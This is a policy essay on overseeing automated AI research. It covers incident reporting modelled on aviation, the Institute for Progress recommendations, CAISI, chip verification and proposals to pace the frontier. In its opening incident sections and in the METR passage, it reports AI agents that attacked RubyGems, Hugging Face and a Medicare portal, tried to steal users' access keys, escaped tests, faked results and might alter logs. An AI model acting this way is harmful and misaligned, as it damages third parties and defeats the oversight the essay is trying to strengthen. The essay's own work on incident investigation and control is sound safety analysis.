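RubyGems noticed the attack on its service at once but didn't know who was responsible. On 11 and 12 May, agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages, and the service stopped new sign-ups for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that three outside researchers traced the attack to OpenAI in September, partly because many of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were responsible and described their tasks as benign.

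The agents had mostly been fetching public documents indirectly from British government websites. But they had also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until more than two months later. RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had succeeded. A prompt report could have told it about the flaw in May. Willison sees two explanations for OpenAI's silence. Either the company could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face break-in, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The first would be a failure of monitoring, which a stricter duty to report would not fix unless companies also had a duty to look for incidents, as LawAI recommends.

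The Australian case is better documented because parliament published almost 100 pages of messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from those messages. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after the email was sent.

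| | RubyGems | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 11–12 May | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| Who noticed first | RubyGems | OpenAI, by 12 August | Hugging Face |
| When the victim learned it was OpenAI | About 4 months later, through outside researchers | 83 days later | About 10 days later |
| When a government heard | OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office | 83 days later, and 92 days for the prime minister's office | Before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July |

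The harm in Australia was small. The portal held no personal records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about the wait between discovery and notification. OpenAI told the government it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Checking facts is a fair reason for a few days' delay but a poor one for 29 days, since OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

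Australia is partly to blame, because its own systems never detected the break-in and its staff took nine days to tell their superiors about it. A single official contact for AI incidents would have shortened the nine-day delay at almost no cost.

European law might not have helped Australia either. Even if OpenAI had told the AI Office within five days of recording the break-in, the Office could have shared confidential details with the Australian government only under a suitable agreement. LawAI says OpenAI has not said whether it reported the break-in to the Office. In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for disclosing such incidents and called for common global standards. The framework is voluntary, and the company could change it.

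### How aviation learns from accidents

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. Unless a crime or accident is involved, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, can't use the reports to punish people, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

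The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the regulator, investigates aviation accidents. It decides what to investigate, can demand records and testimony, and publishes what it finds. It cannot fine anyone or write rules. Airlines and manufacturers help to establish the facts, but the board does the analysis itself. People suing for damages can't use its report as evidence, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

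### What AI could borrow

No-blame reporting would suit AI developers because they are making similar mistakes. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported agents escaping from tests after the same contractor set up the tests wrongly. A confidential report from whichever company noticed first could have warned the other two, as United's could have warned TWA.

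Such a system could take reports from individual staff as well as companies. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May might have told a neutral body about it, even if everyone else at the company ignored them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report violations or serious dangers, but a near miss may not look like either at the time.

LawAI suggests that Europe could protect companies from penalties for incidents they report, as in aviation, or at least treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. A careless company might use reports to avoid punishment, but a time limit on reporting would reduce that risk. Under aviation's ten-day rule, OpenAI would have lost its protection for the Medicare portal incident on 22 August, almost three weeks before it sent the email.

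A standing investigator would improve on what happened at OpenAI, where the company chose the investigators and the dates. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and permission to run the models involved. An investigator with legal powers could require both, and would already have trained staff when the next accident happened.

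### What would not work as well

NASA can protect people's identities because many pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a bulletin mentioned 1,200 agents and a message board, specialists would recognize the company even without its name. Leaving out enough detail to hide the company might also remove the lesson. A reporting system for AI would have to rely more on protection from punishment than on anonymity, and it might share some reports only with developers and governments.

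Aviation investigators also usually know when a crash has happened, but an AI agent can break into a website, copy files and leave unnoticed. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, whereas AI agents may be able to alter the logs that an investigator would need. Victims are therefore an important source of reports. If RubyGems and Hugging Face could both have reported to one office, its staff might have noticed the similarities between the two incidents before outside researchers did.

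Diagnosis is the hardest aspect of the NTSB's work to copy. When the NTSB finds a cracked part, airlines can inspect the same part on all their other aircraft. OpenAI named four patterns of behaviour behind the attack, including cheating and a refusal to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, but it could say only that training "may have contributed" to the model's tendency to use such methods. Nobody can remove that tendency as a mechanic would replace a part, or be sure that retraining has removed it.

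People investigating an AI incident have one advantage over air crash investigators, which is that they can repeat the event many times. They can put the model back in the same situation, safely isolated, and change one thing at a time to see what makes a difference. This requires the original model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that led the attack, which was sensible for security. LawAI wants California to make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and investigators would need that evidence to include the model.

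## Existing agencies: the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

No American agency has the job of monitoring automated AI research, but several already do related work. CAISI tests models, the Commerce Department controls chip exports, the FBI investigates espionage, and the FTC pursues companies that deceive customers. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) explains how such agencies could divide the work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published the report on 6 August. It makes 23 recommendations and calls them "low-regret", meaning that they are cheap or useful even if the risk never appears.

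### What IFP makes of the evidence

IFP was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the government to help find ways to pace automated AI research. The employees argued that full automation was close and would be dangerous.

IFP thinks the evidence suggests that full automation is getting closer. It cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. This probably understates the recent pace, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which IFP also cites, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. IFP finds the evidence on research judgement less clear. On one open problem in AI safety, however, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time.

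In August, IFP was less sure that automation was speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. METR's November assessment has since strengthened the case, though only for one company.

IFP relies more on argument than on measurement when it discusses the dangers. It worries, for example, that if something frightening happened and the government had no plan, the public might demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres, which would block useful AI along with the risky research. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible could still accept this as a reason to prepare, because a panic can produce bad laws whether or not the danger is real.

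### Five criteria and seven areas

According to IFP, any measure the government adopts now should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
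- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

| Area | Recommendations | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Voluntary publication of research data; laws on risk management, incidents and whistleblowers |
| State capacity | 3 | A larger CAISI, clear roles for each agency, better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk strategy | 1 | CAISI guidelines for very fast progress, including thresholds for action |
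| Verification | 6 | Technology for checking how other companies and countries use their AI chips |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defences against cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens |
| America's lead | 7 | Tighter export controls, stronger security, more electricity and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China, joint work by national AI institutes |

The thresholds would inform IFP's plan for pacing, which would move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and products. Anthropic's Jack Clark welcomed the report in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), and compared its proposals to pedals and sensors for a vehicle that may one day need to slow down or change course.

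### What companies would have to disclose

IFP thinks outsiders need five kinds of information:

1. how capable AI is in general, and which inputs drive its progress;
2. how good it is at research tasks;
3. how far each company has automated its own research;
4. how each company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong;
5. how each company intends its models to behave, as set out in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution.

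Some of the proposed figures would help an official tell weak recursion from strong. For example, a company could compare how much computing power it uses for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people. It could also report how often a person reviews each kind of task, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones.

Little of this information reaches the public. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, found no systematic reporting of three figures: the share of research that AI does, the computing power that goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The last might be the most informative, but it would be hard to collect. If a researcher picks one of a model's ten suggestions and then changes it, nobody can easily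 say whose idea it was.

IFP wants Congress to require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour. Disclosing how much research AI does, and how fast research progresses as a result, would remain voluntary.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June, would go further in this respect. IFP reports that it would require reports on internal models that can substantially speed up or automate AI research, so a company might have to tell the government about an acceleration even if nothing had gone wrong. But the bill covers a model that has shown this ability "when unprompted", and research agents usually work on request. A company could argue that a model that automates research only when asked doesn't count. Congress could close this gap by deleting "when unprompted".

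### A larger CAISI

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and repeats its earlier call for a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, including equipment and other costs. IFP does not give CAISI's current budget, but Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million in 2024, so the increase would probably be large. Still, $84 million is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

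Other proposals are of a similar size, such as the America First Policy Institute's $50–100 million a year. IFP treats its own figure as a minimum, perhaps because it also wants the government to build a highly secure data centre for sensitive models. RAND estimates that even a trial version would cost $37–50 million, about half of CAISI's proposed annual budget.

IFP considers CAISI's independence and access more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet and to place staff inside AI companies. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants also work on site, but they have a legal right to be there. IFP does not say whether an AI company could turn CAISI's staff away.

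CAISI would also be the government's central source of AI expertise. It would tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about biological risks, the National Security Agency (NSA) about hacking, and the Treasury about threats to the financial system. This makes sense when experts are scarce, because agencies would otherwise compete to hire the same people.

### Checking what the chips are doing

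The largest practical problem with any limit on automated research is finding out whether others are respecting it. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to set up a consortium to develop the technology, and it describes four approaches:

- **Meters** would record a data centre's power use. Training a model tends to use more power, with large coordinated peaks, than running one.
- **Chips** could report securely on the code they run, as some already do to a limited extent.
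- **Spot checks** would rerun a small sample of a data centre's jobs to see whether the results match.
- **AI inspectors** would read secret records, answer a narrow question such as whether anyone broke an agreement, and then have their memory wiped.

Spot checks resemble tax audits, in that a small sample can catch frequent cheating. If inspectors check a random fraction *p* of all jobs and a company runs *n* forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is

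1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors check 1% of jobs, they have a 95% chance of catching a company that runs 300 forbidden ones. But if the company runs only one, the chance is 1%, so inspectors would have to divide a large training run into many pieces and check some of them. Neither method works if the company uses a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres abroad, using satellites and records of chip sales.

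These methods are better suited to limits on training than to limits on automated research. A research agent is a finished model in use, so a power meter may not distinguish it from a customer's chatbot. Chips could show which model was running, but not necessarily whether it was designing its successor or doing unrelated work. IFP acknowledges that some rules, such as allowing a type of training only when it is meant to make models safer, may be impossible to verify even in principle.

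The field is also tiny, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic counts. To speed it up, IFP proposes a contest in which teams would receive small clusters of chips, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would expose weaknesses cheaply, although a national intelligence service would have far more ways to cheat than the contestants.

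### Buying time with better defences

If hospitals and power companies could fix software flaws within hours, a new model that was good at finding those flaws would be less dangerous. IFP argues that with such defences, AI could progress faster before any slowdown became necessary.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a three-year national effort to give people who maintain important software free access to AI tools for finding and repairing flaws. AI could also translate old code into a programming language that prevents some common security errors. To protect against pathogens, IFP wants companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders, and the CDC to spend $80 million a year on detecting new diseases in travellers, hospitals and wastewater.

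Speed is a problem here too. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to use models as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. It puts the usual lag behind the American frontier at eight months and says AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. At those rates, hacking ability at the frontier roughly triples (2^(8/5) ≈ 3) in the time it takes others to reach today's level. Defenders would therefore have to keep improving, since one round of repairs would soon be out of date.

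These are the easiest of IFP's proposals to justify on cost, because better software security and early warning of epidemics would be useful even if AI progress stopped.

### Do the recommendations meet IFP's own criteria?

**A larger CAISI** meets most of the criteria, because tests for hacking and biological risks are useful however fast AI research goes. It may not meet the one on the risk of misuse. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside companies, pay for some of their safety research, and advise on exports of their products. A company that depended on CAISI in all these ways would find it hard to refuse an improper request, and a president could use the agency to reward a friendly company. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the grants and the export advice to other agencies.

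**Voluntary disclosure** conflicts with IFP's wish to protect cautious companies, because a company that publishes how it divides its chips helps its rivals and may get nothing in return. Legally requiring every large developer to disclose would be fairer. IFP argues that leading companies already know most of the industry's technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial secrecy. These are good reasons for a legal requirement, but IFP rejects that option with little explanation.

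**More electricity and data centres** would be valuable if automated research turned out to be harmless. If it is dangerous, they could increase the danger, because a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main things that might slow the feedback loop. IFP's criteria cover whether a measure is worthwhile when the risk is low, but not whether it does harm when the risk is high. Sarma and colleagues use a better standard, looking for policies that perform well across a range of possible futures.

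IFP would reply that a longer American lead over China gives the government time to manage the risks. It puts the lead at about eight months. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add seven more, and IFP expects tighter chip controls to add "several months". Its best case is a lead of more than two years, so "several" would have to mean at least nine. A longer lead would help only if companies used it for safety. IFP says they could move chips from automated research to safety work, but no recommendation in this group requires them to.

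### OpenAI's blueprint for CAISI

Two months before IFP's report, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposed a bigger role for CAISI. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop ways of measuring progress towards RSI as an urgent priority, and wants developers to share their own measurements with it. CAISI would certify private assessors to check those measurements regularly and examine the models companies use internally. This would improve on present law, because officials could learn about an acceleration before the company released anything.

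OpenAI also proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) that borrows OpenAI's title, argues that OpenAI presents as a list what is really a sequence. Each of these steps depends on the ones before it:

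1. Researchers agree on how to measure RSI and loss of control.
2. CAISI turns the measurements into standards.
3. CAISI trains its own evaluators and certifies private ones.
4. Companies undergo evaluations and audits.
5. Congress overrides the state laws.

Congress could quickly complete the last step, overriding state laws, but the earlier steps may take years. If it acted too soon, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53 before CAISI had anything to enforce in its place. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

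OpenAI partly addresses the sequence by saying that evaluations should become compulsory only once CAISI has the necessary expertise, and that CAISI should take on new duties gradually. But a framework could count as "in place" on the day the president signs it, long before it works. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until an independent body confirms that CAISI can do the job.

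The deadline is a more basic flaw. Suppose CAISI can evaluate 30 models a year, which is just enough if five developers each release one every two months. If automated research then lets each developer release a model every month, there will be 60 a year, and developers could release half of them without a completed evaluation. The rule would therefore become weaker as AI advanced faster. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time when CAISI is late.

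More money would help CAISI, and Khan notes that a House draft bill implies about $100 million a year for it. She expects the main costs to be secure facilities and specialists whom AI companies can pay much more. She doubts that computing power will be the main shortage, because running a model for tests is fairly cheap. Many of the people CAISI needs will have worked for the companies it evaluates, so it will also need rules to keep them away from decisions about their former employers.

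The developers would also influence how CAISI measures RSI, since they would supply the data and help design the methods. If a company helped choose a test on which its progress looked slow, officials might be reassured without good reason. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts check them, and keep the final say. IST has started its own RSI project with an initial grant of $875,000. It says there are still no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

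Khan also questions the need for private assessors. They are useful when the government has more work than it can handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators might be quicker to set up and would not depend on the companies for fees. Ball and others worry that a government could abuse this role, so the choice depends partly on whether one is more worried about companies influencing their auditors or about an agency acting for partisan reasons.

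### Which agency could do what

IFP's division of labour assumes that each agency has the legal power to do its part. For automated AI research, the powers are patchy.

| Function | US body | What it can do now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure progress | CAISI | Study what companies choose to share | Power to demand internal figures; an agreed measure of RSI |
| Test models | CAISI, with help from the NSA and Energy Department | Test models when developers agree | Power to require a test or stop a release |
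| Track computing power | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Control exports of advanced chips | A register of who has the chips, and data on what they use them for |
| Protect secrets | FBI and NSA | Investigate theft and spying (FBI); advise on security (NSA) | A binding security standard for unreleased models |
| Investigate accidents | FBI | Investigate suspected computer crimes | A mandate to find and publish the causes of accidents |
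| Protect whistleblowers | Labor Department | Handle retaliation complaints from staff of listed companies who report fraud | A federal law covering warnings about AI safety |
| Police markets | FTC and Justice Department | Demand information; act against deception and unfair competition | Authority to decide whether research is safe |

The clearest gap among existing agencies is accident investigation. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the FBI could investigate whether anyone had committed a crime, but no agency is responsible for explaining why the AI agents behaved as they did. Whistleblower protection, by contrast, needs only a new law, and a bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

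In January 2024, the government used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require confidential reports from frontier AI developers. That September, it proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalized it. A new version could require developers to report the figures that Sarma and colleagues say are missing.

Existing security work may also miss the insider risk from AI research agents. IFP concentrates on thieves who want to copy a model, but Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents already have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who secretly altered one of these agents might influence the next generation of AI without stealing anything. A security standard would therefore need to cover the changes agents are allowed to make, as well as theft by outsiders.

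Britain's AI Security Institute has a large technical staff, but companies give it access voluntarily. The EU AI Office can demand answers, but mostly about models on the European market. If Congress followed only IFP's advice on funding, CAISI would resemble the British institute. To check an unwilling company, it would also need something like the EU office's powers, extended to internal models.

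CAISI could have accidents even with skilled staff. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the British institute reported a less serious incident of its own during cybersecurity testing. A government that tests dangerous models must be able to contain them, which is another argument for the secure data centre that IFP wants.

### What the Trump administration has done

In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Khan describes its approach as voluntary preclearance, in which companies may submit models to the government before release. Fist and colleagues connect the order with a 30-day early-access programme. Early access can help defenders find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same tools, but a company may have started using a model for research months before the 30 days begin.

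OpenAI's blueprint would make the evaluation compulsory. Around 10 June, Anthropic proposed going further, with a system modelled on aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The developer could still use that model internally unless the rules covered internal use too.

On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings by early December. It can order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. CAISI's staff know which questions to ask about automated research but cannot compel an answer, so the two agencies could achieve more together. But the FTC's main job is to protect consumers and competition,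 so it would struggle to act against a company for reckless research if the company had been honest with its customers.

On 4 October, Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to a new "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

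IFP had wanted the Commerce Department to take the lead, with CAISI as the technical centre. The Force has the senior membership that CAISI lacks, and Clayton's agencies know a great deal about foreign AI. But they mostly work in secret and face legal limits on collecting information about Americans, so they are poorly suited to inspecting American companies. The Force will still need CAISI or a similar body to check whether developers' claims are true.

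The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises a memorandum of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November. The task force will coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse advanced AI, and write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance efforts. It will also take over the job of challenging state AI laws from an earlier department task force.

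By early December, the Force had met the companies that signed the White House accord. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It says they also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether everyone is keeping the agreement. These dates make it easier to check whether the companies are complying, but they don't help enforce the accord.

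### A named person in charge

Financial regulators have long dealt with automated systems that act faster than people can. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* explains that brokers remain responsible for the automated systems they use and must name the people who supervise them. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to name a senior person who answers for each highly autonomous system. This person would need the authority to pause the system and enough knowledge to judge when to do so. The developer would also write down when its staff must review the system's work, and a person would have to give approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor.

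The idea meets IFP's criteria well. It costs little, leaves technical choices to the company, and requires closer supervision only as a system becomes more independent. An official who wanted to know whether people were really directing the research could question the supervisor. If the supervisor could not explain why an agent had chosen its last ten experiments, the official would have reason to doubt that they were.

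But a name on a form doesn't guarantee control. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards, including controls that could have stopped the orders automatically.

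Research agents also work too fast for one person to follow, so a supervisor would need automatic limits, such as a cap on the computing power an agent can use before someone approves more. The supervisor would also need protection from managers who wanted to keep the research going. Without it, the company could appoint someone just to take the blame.

New York may be the best place to try this, because its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to name a person in charge of cybersecurity.

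## Slowing down: the "Pacing the Frontier" proposal

A supervisor who can pause one company's research agents can't pause those of its competitors, who may use the time to catch up. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter that prompted the Institute for Progress's report asked the US government to help solve this problem. They wanted a way to pace AI development, which means deliberately limiting its speed, above all that of automated AI research.

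### What the letter asks for

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. Mowshowitz reprints its few sentences in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Their one request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

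"Pacing the Frontier" does not call for a slowdown yet, so people who disagree about a great deal could sign it. Ball signed but said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, who also works at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An early count found 546 signers at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%), based on LinkedIn's staff figures. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

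Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter plays down the danger. He says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%, and that engineers who disagreed this much about the safety of a bridge would close it. He also doubts that better security or oversight could contain a self-improving system. Mowshowitz shares much of his worry but thinks the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures. The drawback of the vague wording is that a government could grant the request by funding research on verification for years without ever deciding when to use it.

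### What Amodei added

Less than seven weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow down now. Amodei had been persuaded by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and by a sharp speedup in AI progress since about the summer, which came mostly from AI helping to build AI. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaves just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

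Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when others called for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models have the faults that safety researchers need to study. He believes that even one or two extra years, if researchers spent them on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. His case therefore depends on safety researchers using the time well, and Lermen doubts that they can do so as easily as capability researchers.

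Amodei proposes three steps. He wants frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

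On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he considered two ways to pace the frontier more broadly. The law could cap the computing power that companies use to develop new capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain level without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

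### Who agreed and who refused

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the September essay. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not slow automated research, and it would widen the gap between the models companies use and the ones outsiders can see.

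The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already urged the companies to work together. In a letter of 4 September, they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* also criticized the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

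On the day his chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. In September he told the companies to police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can improve its own security without permission, but self-policing works less well for dangers that fall mostly on other people, because the company pays for the precaution and others get most of the benefit.

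Days before the employees' letter appeared, Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, had joined Meta and Microsoft in backing a different letter, which presented openly available models as the path to safety. Openness and pacing are hard to combine because once anyone can download a model, no regulator can make them wait 60 days before using it for research. Nvidia also has money at stake, since it sells the chips companies use to train their models.

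Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should develop AI.

### The Institute for Progress's two-part design

These people did not have to agree on what "pacing" means. Under the Institute for Progress's (IFP) more exact definition, a government would first decide which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If research crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move people and chips to less dangerous work.

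Some of that work would spread existing AI more widely, for example by running models for more customers or building tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The rest would make further automation safer by improving safeguards on models or defences against their misuse. AI could still progress faster than it does today. IFP mainly wants to prevent jumps in hacking ability as large as the one Claude Mythos brought from happening every week or every day.

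Fist and Khan hope that exact thresholds would make agreement easier. People who fear an intelligence explosion would get protection, and sceptics who think one is impossible would give up little by accepting a limit they expect nobody to reach. This is a sensible basis for a compromise, although the sceptics would still have to help pay for the monitoring and trust the government not to lower the threshold later.

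The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing differently, as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. A regulator can test for a capability without understanding how a company does its research, but only once the model exists. IFP's version could take effect earlier, but the regulator would have to know what was happening inside the company.

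### What a regulator would need to know

Suppose a company has 100 blocks of chips. It uses 60 for automated capability research, 10 for safety research and 30 to serve customers. The government wants it to move 20 blocks out of capability research if its acceleration factor passes 3. (All these numbers are invented.)

The regulator would first have to find out whether the company had crossed the threshold. For Anthropic, METR's best estimate was about 2, but it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible. Waiting for certainty would probably mean acting too late, so the regulator would need a rule for uncertain cases, such as acting once there is a 20% chance that the true figure is above 3.

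OpenAI has suggested a different yardstick. On 30 November, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with proof of better safety required at each new level. They would measure intelligence partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of each correct piece)

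A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently. A company that divides text into smaller pieces, or tests on easier text, will get a lower perplexity without having a better model, so a regulator would need a common test. It would also need other evidence, because perplexity doesn't show whether a model can run a research programme.

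It would also be hard to decide which research counts as safety research, because a method that makes training cheaper speeds up both safety and capability work. The company could rename 20 blocks' worth of experiments "safety research" and carry on as before, so the regulator would need access to records of individual computing jobs and would need staff who could understand them.

It would also have to decide how large the incentive should be. If a block earns the company $5 million a month in research and $3 million serving customers, moving it from research to customers costs the company $2 million a month. A subsidy, or a charge on the research, would have to be larger than that. Moving all 20 blocks by subsidy would cost more than $40 million a month. But only the company knows what its research is worth. It would exaggerate the figure to get a larger subsidy, or understate it to get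 a charge low enough to ignore. If the research might bring a permanent lead over everyone else, no realistic subsidy would be large enough.

IFP leaves the choice of incentives open, and asks whether the government should try to influence where the resources go at all. Resources diverted from AI development could also return to it later. For example, revenue from the extra customers could pay for a larger training run next year.

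Finally, the regulator needs to know how long it has. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about full automation by 2028. Either date leaves time to write thresholds, but 2028 would leave very little time to test them.

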